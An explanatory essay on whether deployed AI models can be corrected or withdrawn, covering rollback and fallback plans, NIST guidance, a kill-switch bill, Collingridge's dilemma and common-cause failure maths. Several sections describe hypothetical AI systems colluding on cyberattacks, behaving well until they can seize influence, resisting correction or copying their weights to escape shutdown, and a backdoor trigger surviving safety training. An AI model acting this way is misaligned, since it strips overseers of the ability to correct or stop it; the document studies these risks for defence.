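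A developer with a good plan may still be reluctant to use it. Pulling a model breaks customers' products, loses revenue and may breach contracts. Less cautious rivals can pick up the customers, and openly released models may soon have the same dangerous abilities. The framework could also do some harm if companies test less before release because they expect to be able to correct a model afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest refunds, exceptions to contracts that guarantee uninterrupted service, and a shared insurance pool, like those that shipowners run, to cover part of a company's losses when it has to pull a model. These remedies mainly address the financial losses and do less about a rival that keeps a similar model running.

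### Safe fallback

A blog post from early 2024 proposed going further and making fallbacks a legal requirement, an idea it called "safe fallback". In the future it described, AI systems might set drug doses for hospital patients, coordinate food supplies and help run nuclear plants, and switching them off abruptly could cost lives. People will hesitate to use an off switch that does that much damage, so they can rely on switching off a dangerous model only if something weaker and more trustworthy is ready to take over.

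The author thought developers would not prepare well enough on their own, because they keep the profits from running a model while other people would bear most of the harm from a disaster. Governments already require hospitals to have backup power, and the author wanted a similar rule for AI services. This was partly because GPT-4 had started producing nonsense a few weeks earlier and OpenAI had taken seven hours to fix it. The fault did little harm in a chatbot, but a similar one would be serious in a service that hospitals relied on.

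The main example concerns cyber-defense. GPT-5, which did not exist yet, is watching for attacks on a company's network. The steps run like this:

1. OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are colluding to launch a cyberattack, which means that it can't trust them to defend anyone against one.
2. It sends a fallback notice to the customers that use GPT-5 for cyber-defense.
3. It immediately reroutes their requests to GPT-4, and changes the format of the prompts to suit the older model.
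4. OpenAI makes its detection of attempts to get around the model's safeguards more sensitive, and the customer brings in human security experts to provide extra monitoring.
5. Depending on the threat, OpenAI may also move other GPT-5 customers to GPT-4.
6. GPT-5 returns once OpenAI has stopped the threat, analyzed it and made the necessary fixes.

OpenAI and its customer have worked out and tested all of this beforehand. The human experts have to be on call already, and GPT-4 needs prompts that someone has tried on it.

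The plan depends on credible reports of collusion, and copies of a model that colluded more carefully might not trigger any. While the model is out of service, the customer has weaker defenses at a moment when attackers, possibly including the model's accomplices, have the most to gain. Before the model returns, the fix has to be good enough to justify trusting a model that has already plotted an attack. Withdrawing the model is probably still better than leaving it to protect the network.

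The author had spent only about 15 hours on the idea, asked readers to treat it as tentative, and left several practical problems open. The fallback models might need chips that sit idle most of the time. Developers might have to build fallback systems in secret, so that a misaligned model couldn't learn how they work and interfere.

The largest problem is what to fall back to after several years of models that might be misaligned. Going back far enough to reach one that is clearly safe could mean giving up many generations of progress. An older fallback is easier to trust, but switching to it is more disruptive. If the gap grows, withdrawing one model starts to become as disruptive as withdrawing AI as a whole. Narrow AI systems and software without AI might help, and the author wanted researchers to study both.

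### What official guidance has taken up

US government guidance included the basic idea before either proposal. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The "manage" function in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for organizations to have working mechanisms, and people who know they are responsible, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that perform in ways inconsistent with their intended use.

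myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, an online copy of that item with commentary, explains superseding as bypassing. Deactivating is close to model withdrawal. Disengaging could be something smaller, such as a hospital ceasing to use a model that stays in service elsewhere. EPIC, a US privacy organization, summarizes NIST's accompanying advice as a call for protocols, resources and metrics for these decisions.

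The item has spread into the checklists that companies use. Secure Controls Framework's *Responsibility To Supersede, Deactivate and/or Disengage AI & Autonomous Technologies* (2026) repeats it almost word for word and adds that organizations should define the criteria for acting. This shows that the idea has become standard on paper, but not that any particular company could quickly take a faulty model out of service. The item sets no deadline, and it applies to systems that "demonstrate" unintended performance, so it would not cover a model whose fault stays hidden. NIST is revising the whole framework.

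The group that developed the deployment-corrections framework was also the first to take it up. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which describes the 2023 paper as "our report", presents the framework's measures as one layer of protection among several. It calls for developers to set thresholds for using these measures and to log and monitor continuously.

The phrase then appeared in a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would direct the Department of Homeland Security to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". Its measures would match the severity of the risk and include slowing a model down, disabling some of its capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The department would also have to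 consider whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill would require companies to be able to stop the model and shut it down, but the department would only have to consider requiring them to be able to move customers to a backup. This is roughly the opposite of the safe-fallback proposal, in which the fallback makes the switch usable. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

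In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said that a legal minimum could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies would meet and go no further. He also thought it very unlikely that the government could use such a law immediately to solve problems like a cyber intrusion. The worry about a false baseline is reasonable if regulators check only that a switch exists, but weaker if they ask for the results of rehearsing its use.

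### Older faults, unwilling customers and published weights

A rollback brings back the older model's faults. That model may be easier to trick, or make mistakes that its successor had stopped making. The usual reply is that known faults are easier to deal with than unknown ones, because customers have already learned to work around them. An older and weaker model can also do less damage if it turns out to be misaligned.

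This reply doesn't help much with a shared fault. In the Model D case, the company suspects a shared fault, so its customers need a fallback from another source. The backstop is then only as good as the best replacement without the fault, and whether one exists depends on how developers train their models.

Customers may also resist the switch. The developer of a hosted model decides where their requests go, but they can leave for a rival, sue, or lobby against the decision. Refunds and better contracts should reduce the resistance. Exempting the customers who would suffer most is more tempting but more dangerous. The essential users who keep their access to Model D go on receiving corrupted answers until the full shutdown. In the leaked model case, the company decides against keeping approved customers connected because attackers could break into their accounts. A misaligned model can do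 a lot of harm in a hospital or a power company, so those customers need the best fallbacks more than exemptions.

Published weights are the hardest case, because nobody can recall them. O'Brien and colleagues note in an appendix that most AI use, particularly at large scale, runs on cloud companies' computers. Those companies could help trace and switch off a dangerous model even if its weights are public, but they couldn't reach copies that people run on their own machines. If a weaker public model has been sending requests to a developer's stronger hosted model as part of an attack, the developer can also block its access. Beyond these measures, withdrawal is of little use for published models, and the House bill likewise covers only companies that offer a model to others through a hosted service or something similar.

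The backstop also doesn't cover models that are not yet in service, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that break-in, according to Broadband Breakfast. But the bill covers only systems offered to outside users, and an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing.

### What a working rollback needs

A developer that says it can roll back a model is making a claim that others can check. Putting the two proposals together, it needs at least the following:

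- the weights of an older model, along with the system prompt and filters that go with it;
- enough chips to run that model for everyone who has to move;
- control over every copy of the faulty model, including those that partners hold;
- a trigger that it chose in advance, and someone with the authority to act on it at any hour;
- customers who have tried their own prompts and software on the older model;
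- contracts that allow the switch;
- a test that the withdrawn model must pass before it returns.

Three measurements would show how much of this exists. One is the number of hours from the first sign of trouble to the end of the switch. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours, but it began three days after the company had finished releasing the update. A faster switch would have saved a day at most, while faster detection and a faster decision could have saved more. The acceptable delay depends on the use. A student can wait a day for a chatbot tutor, but a few seconds without control could be disastrous for a self-driving car.

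Another measure is the share of uses that have a tested fallback. Counting requests would be misleading, because chatbot conversations could make up nearly all the traffic and the few requests that set drug doses would barely affect the share. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers keep records that separate individual, commercial and safety-critical customers, so that they can warn the critical ones first. Developers could use the same records to report the share for critical uses separately. A fallback that a customer has written into a plan but never tried should probably not count.

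The last is how many older models a developer keeps ready, and how far back they go. Keeping only the previous version is cheap and may be enough when the latest update introduced the fault, as with GPT-4o. When the origin of the fault is unknown, a developer would want at least one model from before the suspect training began, and would need to know how much worse customers' work gets with it. That loss is likely to grow each year as customers build on newer models, so the developer would have to measure it again with every release.

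## The view that both abilities decline together

If going back to an older model costs customers more each year, taking a faulty model out of service also gets harder each year. Some people think other ways of correcting AI, such as patches and new rules, get harder for the same reason. This view attributes both declines to one cause, so it doesn't have to assume that correction requires withdrawal.

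In the slow version of this view, AI gradually becomes harder to withdraw and to correct as society builds around it. In the fast version, a misaligned system becomes capable enough to stop people from correcting it, which could happen even if hardly anyone depended on AI.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The slow version of this view starts from the "dilemma of control" that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't yet know which changes it needs. By the time its harms are clear, change has become "costly and slow". In his example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in gasoline.

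Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much, so he looked for ways to keep a technology easy to correct after it had spread. He called a decision *corrigible* if people could find out quickly and cheaply that it was mistaken, and then undo the damage quickly and cheaply. Four things determine how corrigible a decision is:

- *Monitoring cost*, which is what people spend on looking for mistakes.
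- *Error cost*, the harm a mistake does until someone corrects it.
- *Control cost*, the cost of applying the remedy.
- *Response time*, or how long the remedy takes.

Entrenchment makes technologies harder to change because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others. This affects small changes as well as removal. Getting rid of leaded gasoline took decades, even though it meant changing only the fuel, not giving up cars.

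The same could happen with AI. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims. In the first month a clerk reads every result, and the insurer can rewrite the model's instructions in an afternoon. Five years later the payment system acts on the model's output automatically, engineers have tuned a fraud detector to the model's usual mistakes, and the clerk who would have noticed a bad result does other work. A patch that makes the model more accurate may make the fraud detector less reliable, so the insurer has to retest everything. All four costs have gone up, even if the insurer wants to change only one behavior.

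Wider use can also help, though, because more users may notice a fault sooner. If a fault harms 10 people a day, takes 30 days to notice and takes another 5 to correct, it harms 350 people. With ten times as many users, it harms 100 people a day. If they notice it in 3 days, it harms 800 people, 500 of them during the 5 days it takes to correct. If users can't see the fault, noticing it still takes 30 days and it harms 3,500. Wide use can therefore speed up the discovery of visible faults, as it did with GPT-4o, but it makes slow correction much more harmful and helps least with faults users can't see.

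### What it costs to stay able to correct

Collingridge admitted that keeping a technology easy to correct is usually expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, thought this undermined Collingridge's advice. How much to spend on finding and fixing mistakes depends on how bad they will be, which Collingridge held nobody can predict early on. In 1908, estimating the cost of monitoring air pollution was as impossible as foreseeing the pollution. The mistakes might also be trivial or rare. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS cure, a less flexible approach may be reasonable.

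Croy himself proposed, more modestly, that some of the alternatives under development should always be easy to correct and that monitoring should start early. He applied this to teaching software, preferring programs that advise teachers over programs that decide for them. Teachers can adapt to unusual cases, so a system that leaves decisions to them is easier to correct.

His criticism is good, but it weakens as people learn more. Croy pointed out that people could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of a car in 1908. Much the same is true of AI now, at least for faults like flattery that have already happened. It is less true of hidden misalignment, because people disagree about how much harm it could do.

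*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that experience since Collingridge wrote refutes the claim that control is impossible, although the tension he described is real. Industrial democracies have managed some kinds of risk well. One kind comes from new technologies that do harm in familiar ways, such as emitting a known pollutant. Another comes from systems like nuclear power and aviation, where a fairly small number of competent organizations can build precaution into equipment and training. Regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road before they started cleaning them up.

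The same article lists the kinds of risk that have been harder to manage, including those from newly identified mechanisms, those that depend on how people respond to a technology, and those from diffuse, poorly defined capabilities. AI seems to belong on this second list, although regulators have something of the advantage they have with nuclear plants because the largest hosted models are concentrated in a few companies. The article also cautions that the approach in its success stories, letting harm grow and then catching up, works only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

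Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), argue that scholars often cite the dilemma but ignore the rest of Collingridge's account of why correction fails. He identified three obstacles besides entrenchment. The first is competition, because rivals may all try to perfect the same design and stop looking for alternatives. The second is dogmatism, where people with a stake in a technology shield it from criticism. In the 1930s, for instance, findings by the leading authority on environmental lead fixed a mistaken limit for safe exposure. The third is scale. Large, expensive installations that take years to build and need special infrastructure may be cheap to run, but mistakes in them are slow and costly to correct. Data centers for AI have most of these features, although operators can replace the models running on them much faster than they could redesign a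 nuclear plant.

Genus and Stirling also find gaps in Collingridge's account. He wanted the people affected by a technology to take part in decisions about it, but he did not explain how to identify them or how they could influence those decisions against powerful interests. His preference for small, reversible steps is also hard to reconcile with problems that need large changes quickly. These gaps matter for AI because a technology can be easy to correct and still go uncorrected if the people it harms have no say.

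### Fixes that work for a while

Collingridge assumed that technology doesn't resist correction. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, dropped that assumption in *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes how a society might lose control over AI without a sudden coup.

His story has two parts. The first begins with the fact that trial and error works much better for goals that people can measure. Persuading a voter is easier than helping the voter decide whom to support, and reducing reported crimes is easier than preventing crime. AI trained on such measures would widen the gap between what people can measure and what they want. Police forces could bring down complaints by suppressing them, and companies could raise profits by manipulating their customers.

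For a while people would correct these problems as they came up, by improving the measures and banning the worst abuses. But as the systems became more complicated, the corrections would become too hard for people to work out, and they would hand that job to AI as well. That AI would have the same weakness, because it would also pursue something measurable. Eventually, in Christiano's account, millions of systems pursuing simple goals would in effect oppose any large attempt at repair.

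Withdrawing AI also gets harder over the same period. Some countries might slow AI down sharply, but they would fall behind economically and militarily. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they would be getting richer and informed observers would disagree about whether the new arrangements were worse than the old ones.

The second part concerns systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well in order to be given more of it. If such systems survived training, they would behave usefully until a failure could happen that people would be unable to recover from. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster might then set off a chain of failures in automated services. Christiano thinks people would struggle to withstand this unless they had already made a large and expensive effort to depend less on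 machines. Afterwards, people would probably be unable to get rid of the systems that caused it.

Small failures beforehand might not prompt that effort. Christiano suggests that if developers were good at catching small failures early, there might be no medium-sized ones to alarm anybody.

The argument is weakest on how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, which Christiano says he doesn't know. He has also said his median expectation is that people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. His story describes how things would go wrong if they failed, so it can be right about the mechanism even if the outcome is unlikely.

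### When no particular model is at fault

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar outcome without any influence-seeking systems. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Voting and consumer choice give people explicit influence, and being needed gives them implicit influence. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Companies need workers, and workers' wages buy what companies sell. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labor for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

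If AI became a better substitute for people in almost every role, both kinds of influence would weaken. Strikes would lose their force, and households would have less to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. The losses would reinforce one another, because companies that gained from replacing workers could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion against anyone trying to reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues think this could make the loss of influence effectively irreversible, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

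This is a problem for people who rely on withdrawing faulty models, because every model in the story might be doing what its owner intended. There would then be no faulty model to withdraw, and replacing one model with another would change nothing. The remaining corrections are laws and policies, which the companies and states in the story have less and less reason to adopt.

It is also the most speculative part of the slow version. Labor's share of income held steady through a century of new machines, which is some evidence that the economy adjusts. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people the more complex work, whereas AI may take over that work too. Little of this has shown up so far, and most of the executives in the 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment at their firms.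 *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, argues that they also assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled while people were still needed for much of the work, they would keep some of the influence that comes from it.

### Authority without an alternative

Two papers from October 2026 apply the slow version to a single organization. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) reviews research on how countries and institutions keep control of the AI they use, and distinguishes two abilities. *Authoritative corrigibility* means that well-founded evidence of a problem can reach someone who has the power to change what the organization does and who must respond with reasons. *Retained option value* means that the organization still has a workable alternative after committing itself, such as a different supplier or a simpler process.

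Tran imagines two hospitals. In one, an oversight committee can order a system suspended, but the hospital has nothing safe to use in its place. In the other, the hospital could easily switch suppliers, but nobody has to consider a complaint about the current one. Neither hospital is likely to correct a fault.

Entrenchment tends to produce hospitals like the first one. Leaving a supplier can mean rewriting software, moving large amounts of data, rebuilding custom versions of a model and retraining staff, so a contractual right to leave is weak evidence that the hospital can. Tran would give more weight to a tested migration or a funded continuity plan. These cost money every year, so a hospital under financial pressure has a reason to cut them while nothing is going wrong.

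The second hospital shows that an institution can have one ability without the other. It may have alternatives and never use them, for reasons unrelated to dependence. Tran's framework explains how both abilities could decline, but it does not show that they have. The published indicators Tran examined for the United States, China and France contained a good deal of information about resources but very little about whether institutions corrected anything or could have left a supplier.

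Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply similar reasoning to the off switch. They accept that in many settings people can turn a model off. This works when people notice the danger in time, can trace it to machines they control, and can stop those machines without causing something worse. Dependence undermines the last condition, because an organization may still have legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet face strong pressure to leave it running when nothing else can do its essential work.

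They list six things that affect whether people can intervene:

- whether they can find the source of the trouble;
- whether they can observe what the system is doing;
- whether someone has the authority to act;
- whether they can isolate the parts that need stopping;
- how far important work depends on the system;
- whether there is an independent fallback.

All six matter for both patches and shutdowns, although dependence and fallbacks matter more for shutdowns. Sienicki and Sienicki don't try to quantify them. They point out that one item can both help and hurt, since extra copies of a system keep a service running when one copy fails but also make the system harder to stop.

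People who hold this view do not think the decline is inevitable. Independent fallbacks, human skills kept in practice, and rehearsed transitions would all make interrupting the AI less disruptive. On the slow version of this view, anyone willing to pay for these measures can still act, but the measures will look wasteful in most years and become more expensive the longer people wait.

### One critical try

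The fast version leaves much less room for correction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, argue that developers will have only one chance to align the first AI powerful enough to defeat humanity. Yudkowsky called this the "first critical try" in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, and they made the case at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

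The word "critical" is easy to misread. Developers can train and test as many weaker models as they like. The critical try is the first one in which a failure would be impossible to recover from. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Some level of capability is high enough that an AI which acted against humanity would succeed.
2. A misaligned AI at that level would have a reason to prevent correction, because people who changed its goals or switched it off would stop it from achieving them.
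3. Being able to defeat humanity includes being able to prevent correction. Patches and model withdrawal would both fail.
4. Developers can safely test their methods only on AI below that level.
5. Therefore, whatever method they use has to work the first time they apply it above that level.

Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and keeps the goal, so the second step doesn't require the AI to hate anyone or to value its own existence. The third step covers withdrawal because such an AI could, for instance, copy its weights to machines that the developer doesn't control, which would leave the developer in the same position as after a leak.

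Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back. Engineers may also lose the ability to send corrections. In November 1982, controllers sent new battery software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars. The software accidentally overwrote data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth, and NASA never regained contact. Unlike a probe, an AI might also resist correction.

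These five steps establish only that there is one critical try, not that it will fail. To argue that it will, Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that methods developed on weaker AI are unlikely to carry over to the AI in that critical try. They hold that developers grow modern AI through training without understanding what goes on inside it, and that some problems appear only once a system is capable enough to have new options. For example, an AI too weak to overpower its developers gains nothing by trying, and might begin to consider it only once it had a real chance of succeeding. Because they expect failure, they want an international agreement to stop anyone from building such a system.

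### Warning signs from weaker systems

The usual reply is that dangerous behavior will appear in weaker systems first, while people can still learn from it. In a 2022 response to Yudkowsky, Christiano accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical try but rejected the idea that developers can learn nothing from earlier failures. In his view, they can study deception and influence-seeking in models too weak to do lasting damage, see which methods fail, and improve them, much as engineers do in other fields.

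The clumsy break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to this, and Kapoor and Narayanan read it the same way. Sienicki and Sienicki also question the argument's second step. They accept that more resources or continued operation could help a system reach its goal, but say it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

People who hold the fast view can accept that warning signs will appear and still doubt that they will be enough. Developers would have to recognize each sign, and their repair would have to remove the underlying fault and keep working in more capable systems. Training that stops a weak model from misbehaving might also teach a stronger one to misbehave less visibly. Christiano's worry about missing medium-sized failures is a similar reason for doubt, although his conclusion is less pessimistic.

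Much of the disagreement is about how much the last system that people could still correct would differ from the first that they couldn't. If capabilities rise gradually, the two will be similar, and what worked on one has a fair chance of working on the other. Developers would also have had more time with the weaker one. If capabilities jump, or if a small gain makes a new kind of action possible, the earlier experience will be a poor guide. Gradual progress reduces the difference but doesn't remove it, because there will still be a first system that people can't correct.

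### By degrees, or past a point

In the slow version, correction gets harder as people build around AI. How much harder depends on choices about suppliers, staff and fallbacks, and someone could in principle measure the change each year. A country that used little AI would face little of this risk. In the fast version, correction might seem to get easier as developers became better at patching, until a system arrived that made it impossible. That system might have no customers and run on its developer's own machines, in a society that could give up AI without much trouble.

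Christiano's scenario falls between them. It has a point of no return, but where that point lies depends on how much people have automated, since a society with fewer automated police forces and armies could recover from a larger failure. He also thinks that if AI advanced fast enough, the same basic problems would arise inside an AI lab instead of across the world. Even if AI advanced more slowly, the time people had to change course might seem brief to an onlooker.

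The two versions need different precautions. In the slow version, a hospital that keeps a tested fallback makes correction easier. In the fast version, the fallback helps only if the developer can still cut off the faulty model. The agreement that Yudkowsky and Soares want would stop anyone from making the critical try, but companies could keep building their work around the models they already have.

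## When losing one ability means losing the other

Everyone in this debate agrees that giving up AI altogether gets harder as people come to depend on it. They disagree about whether correcting it therefore gets harder too, partly because the meaning of "withdraw" can shift within an argument.

"Withdraw" can mean two things in the argument that AI can't be corrected because it can't be withdrawn. If it means giving up AI as a whole, the argument is valid, but its premise that correction requires the ability to withdraw is false as a general rule, since OpenAI corrected GPT-4o while ChatGPT kept running. If it means taking one model out of service, that premise is much more plausible, at least for faults that patches can't be trusted to remove. But then the adoption figures don't support the claim that AI can't be withdrawn, because they describe the use of AI in general. The argument sounds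 convincing when people use the first meaning to judge whether withdrawal is possible and the second to judge whether correction requires it.

### Three interchangeable models

Suppose a country's hospitals, banks and offices run on three models, A, B and C, from three companies. Each model does a third of the work, and each company has enough spare chips to handle 50% more than it does now. Customers have already tested their software on all three models.

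If A, B or C develops a fault, customers can move its work to the other two, which then do half each. The country can therefore remove any one model, but not all three at once, because nothing would be left to do the work.

Even if we cannot remove all models at once, we may still be able to remove any one of them. To conclude that we can't is to treat a fact about the whole as a fact about each part, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the classic fallacies as the fallacy of division. For example, a city that can't close all its bridges on the same day can still close any one of them for repairs.

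If the companies add chips as the work grows, dependence on AI could double, making it far harder to give up, while model A's work stays as easy to move as before. Even a fault in all three models may be manageable if someone has a repair, because the country can withdraw, fix and restore the models one at a time.

The example no longer holds when one model does most of the work. Suppose A does 90% and the others 5% each. With the same proportion of spare chips, B and C together could take over only 5% of the total, leaving 85% undone. Removing A would then be almost as disruptive as removing everything, so the fallacy would cause little error. To distinguish these two countries, one would need to know how the work is divided and how much spare capacity there is, not just how many people use AI.

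### What "implies" could mean

People who say that losing the power to withdraw AI implies losing the power to correct it may not mean that the first loss logically guarantees the second. A guarantee would mean that no society ever loses the first power and keeps the second, and the country with three interchangeable models is a counterexample.

People who say that losing the ability to withdraw an AI means losing the ability to correct it might mean that the first loss is evidence of the second. The second is then more likely where the first has occurred. An auditor who learns that a hospital can't work for a day without its AI might reasonably bet that the hospital is also slow to test patches. The pattern can hold despite many exceptions, so the auditor should still check how the hospital handles patches.

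Or they might mean that the same things cause both losses. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that when two events occur together more often than chance would predict, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates this with a barometer, which often falls before a storm. A drop in air pressure causes both the barometer's fall and the storm, and someone who already knows the pressure can't improve their forecast by checking the barometer.

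For AI, the most likely causes of losing both abilities are dependence, concentration and lost skill. Dependence makes both removal and small changes harder, as Collingridge argued. Concentration leaves customers with fewer alternatives and can spread a fault more widely. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research suggesting that organizations that adopt the same model, or models trained on the same data, tend to fail the same people. Staff who no longer do a job can't take it back when the model is withdrawn, and they may stop noticing the model's mistakes.

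These causes don't always push both abilities in the same direction. When most people use one hosted model, it may be harder to replace because they have little to switch to, but easier to correct because its developer can patch it for everyone within a day.

A common cause also explains a general pattern better than it explains a particular case. In Reichenbach's example, the two leading actors in a touring theater company usually eat together, and bad food sometimes makes them both ill. With the encyclopedia's numbers, each is ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with about 2.9% if their illnesses were unrelated. But when both are ill, the chance that they ate bad food is about 88%, so bad food is not always the cause. Similarly, a hospital that can neither drop its AI nor correct it may have become too dependent on it, or may just be badly run.

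The converse also fails, because regaining the ability to withdraw AI would not repair it. Even the cheap recall that Sutcliffe proposed in 2023 would not have shown how to make the models safe. A society that switched off its models would stop the harm they were doing, which counts as a correction, but the models would have the same faults when it switched them on again.

### When nothing smaller will do

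Since withdrawing AI as a whole is itself one way to stop harm, losing it always removes one possible correction. The loss matters little if a patch or a replacement would have worked. The argument goes through only under certain conditions:

- *Patches do not hold.* The fault returns after the developer's fix, or continues where tests don't reach. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite an experiment in which standard safety training failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behavior.
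- *Replacements share the fault.* Customers can switch to another model, but the same problem goes with them.
- *Nobody able to order a withdrawal will do so.* A sound replacement is ready, but the people with authority over the faulty model leave it running, perhaps because they fear losing customers to a rival.
- *The harm outlasts or resists removal.* The model has already caused damage that continues without it, or it acts to keep itself running.

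Except where the damage is already done, every case requires patches to fail, because a patch that removes the fault makes the rest unnecessary. Any one of the other three is then enough to make model withdrawal fail, but they affect the argument differently.

If a faulty model's replacements share its fault, giving up AI would still stop the harm, so losing the ability to give it up is an important loss. If people won't withdraw one faulty model, they are unlikely to withdraw all of them, so making that harder changes little, though dependence on AI may be one reason for their reluctance. If the harm continues after the model is removed, giving up AI wouldn't help either. For example, switching off every model wouldn't recover stolen medical records. A model that has copied itself elsewhere is a mixed case, because a wider shutdown might reach the copies.

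The argument is therefore most convincing for shared faults. How often it holds depends on how often patching and replacement both fail on the same fault.

### Putting numbers on shared failure

Engineers face a similar problem with backup equipment. A chemical plant might fit two pressure sensors so that one still works if the other breaks, but if both take their reading through the same opening in a pipe, a single blockage disables both. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, distinguishes the *root cause*, here the blockage, from the *coupling factor*, the feature that exposes both devices to it. Coupling factors include shared designs, software, procedures and staff. A patch and a replacement from the same developer could share all four.

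In 1975, K. N. Fleming introduced the *beta-factor model*, perhaps the most common way of estimating such failures. It divides each device's failures into those that affect only that device and those that affect every device at once. The share that affects every device is β (beta).

To apply it here, treat patching and replacement as two devices, either of which could deal with a fault by itself. Let q be the chance that patching fails on a given fault, and suppose that replacement fails equally often. The chance that both fail is then

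βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term, βq, is the chance of a shared failure that defeats both patching and replacement. Each can also fail independently with probability (1 − β)q, so the chance that both do is ((1 − β)q)². Adding the two terms counts a small overlap twice, which makes little difference here.

If each fails on one fault in five, q is 0.2, and the results are:

| β | Shared failures | Separate failures that coincide | Chance that both fail |
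|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.0725 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The last column is the share of faults that only withdrawing AI as a whole would stop. That would be 40 out of 1,000 faults if patching and replacement failed independently, and 200 out of 1,000 if they always failed together. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured q or β for AI.

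Shared failures make extra fallbacks less useful. Suppose customers have a second replacement, which also fails one time in five. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three models fail drops from 0.04 to 0.008. If β is 0.5, it drops only from 0.11 to 0.101. Three interchangeable models are therefore much less reassuring when one company trained them all, or when their developers used the same data and methods.

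Dung and Mai make the same point about methods for keeping AI safe. If ten methods each fail one time in ten and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If their failures coincide perfectly, the chance is one in ten. In the beta-factor model, if a tenth of each method's failures come from a cause that makes all ten fail (β = 0.1), the chance of total failure is about one in a hundred.

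Dung and Mai also give a reason to expect some shared failures. They compared seven training methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. The three methods that fit most easily into current practice, which include learning from human ratings and learning from another AI's ratings, were vulnerable to the same five conditions. One of the five is that the model learns to deceive early in training. A developer that uses these methods for both the patch and the replacement could therefore see both fail for the same reason. Dung and Mai describe the comparison as exploratory, and it rests on reasoning rather than experiments.

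### What β might be for AI

β is usually small for ordinary hardware. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist in an international safety standard that gives values from 0.5% to 10%, depending on the type of part. A checklist from 1987 goes up to 30% for equipment that scores worst in every category, including similarity.

AI models may well do worse. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of tests, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This isn't an estimate of β, because it concerns exam questions rather than misalignment and counts only cases where both models failed.

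It also isn't clear how much of the agreement is due to the models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the same kind of data and accounted for some questions being harder than others. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. They also showed that similarity within a group of very similar models can go undetected, because questions that all of them get wrong look like hard questions.

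Two models can fail together because a question is hard, which makes difficulty a common cause in Reichenbach's sense. But this explanation is little help to someone choosing a fallback, because both models are still wrong. A β for fallbacks should count such failures as shared, even if the two models have nothing unusual in common.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out time, so two faults count equally even if one took an hour to correct and the other took a year. Developers usually try a patch first and turn to a replacement if the patch fails, and the harm continues in the meantime. Versions of the model for hardware do include time, because a broken sensor goes unnoticed until the next test. Testing twice as often roughly halves the chance that a shared failure has disabled both sensors when they are needed. More frequent testing would help with AI only if the tests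 could find the fault.

It also counts a fault in a chatbot's jokes the same as one in a system that sets drug doses, so a low overall figure could hide a high one for the uses that matter most. And it counts replacement as available whenever a sound model exists, although switching may be ruinously expensive for some customers.

Patching and replacement are unlikely to fail equally often, either. Rausand and Lundteigen suggest using the geometric mean of the two failure rates when they are of similar size, and warn that the results may be unrealistic otherwise. Suppose patching fails on 40% of faults and replacement on 1%. The geometric mean is about 6.3%, and with β at 0.5 the formula puts the chance that both fail at about 3.3%. But that chance can't be higher than 1%, because replacement fails on only 1% of faults.

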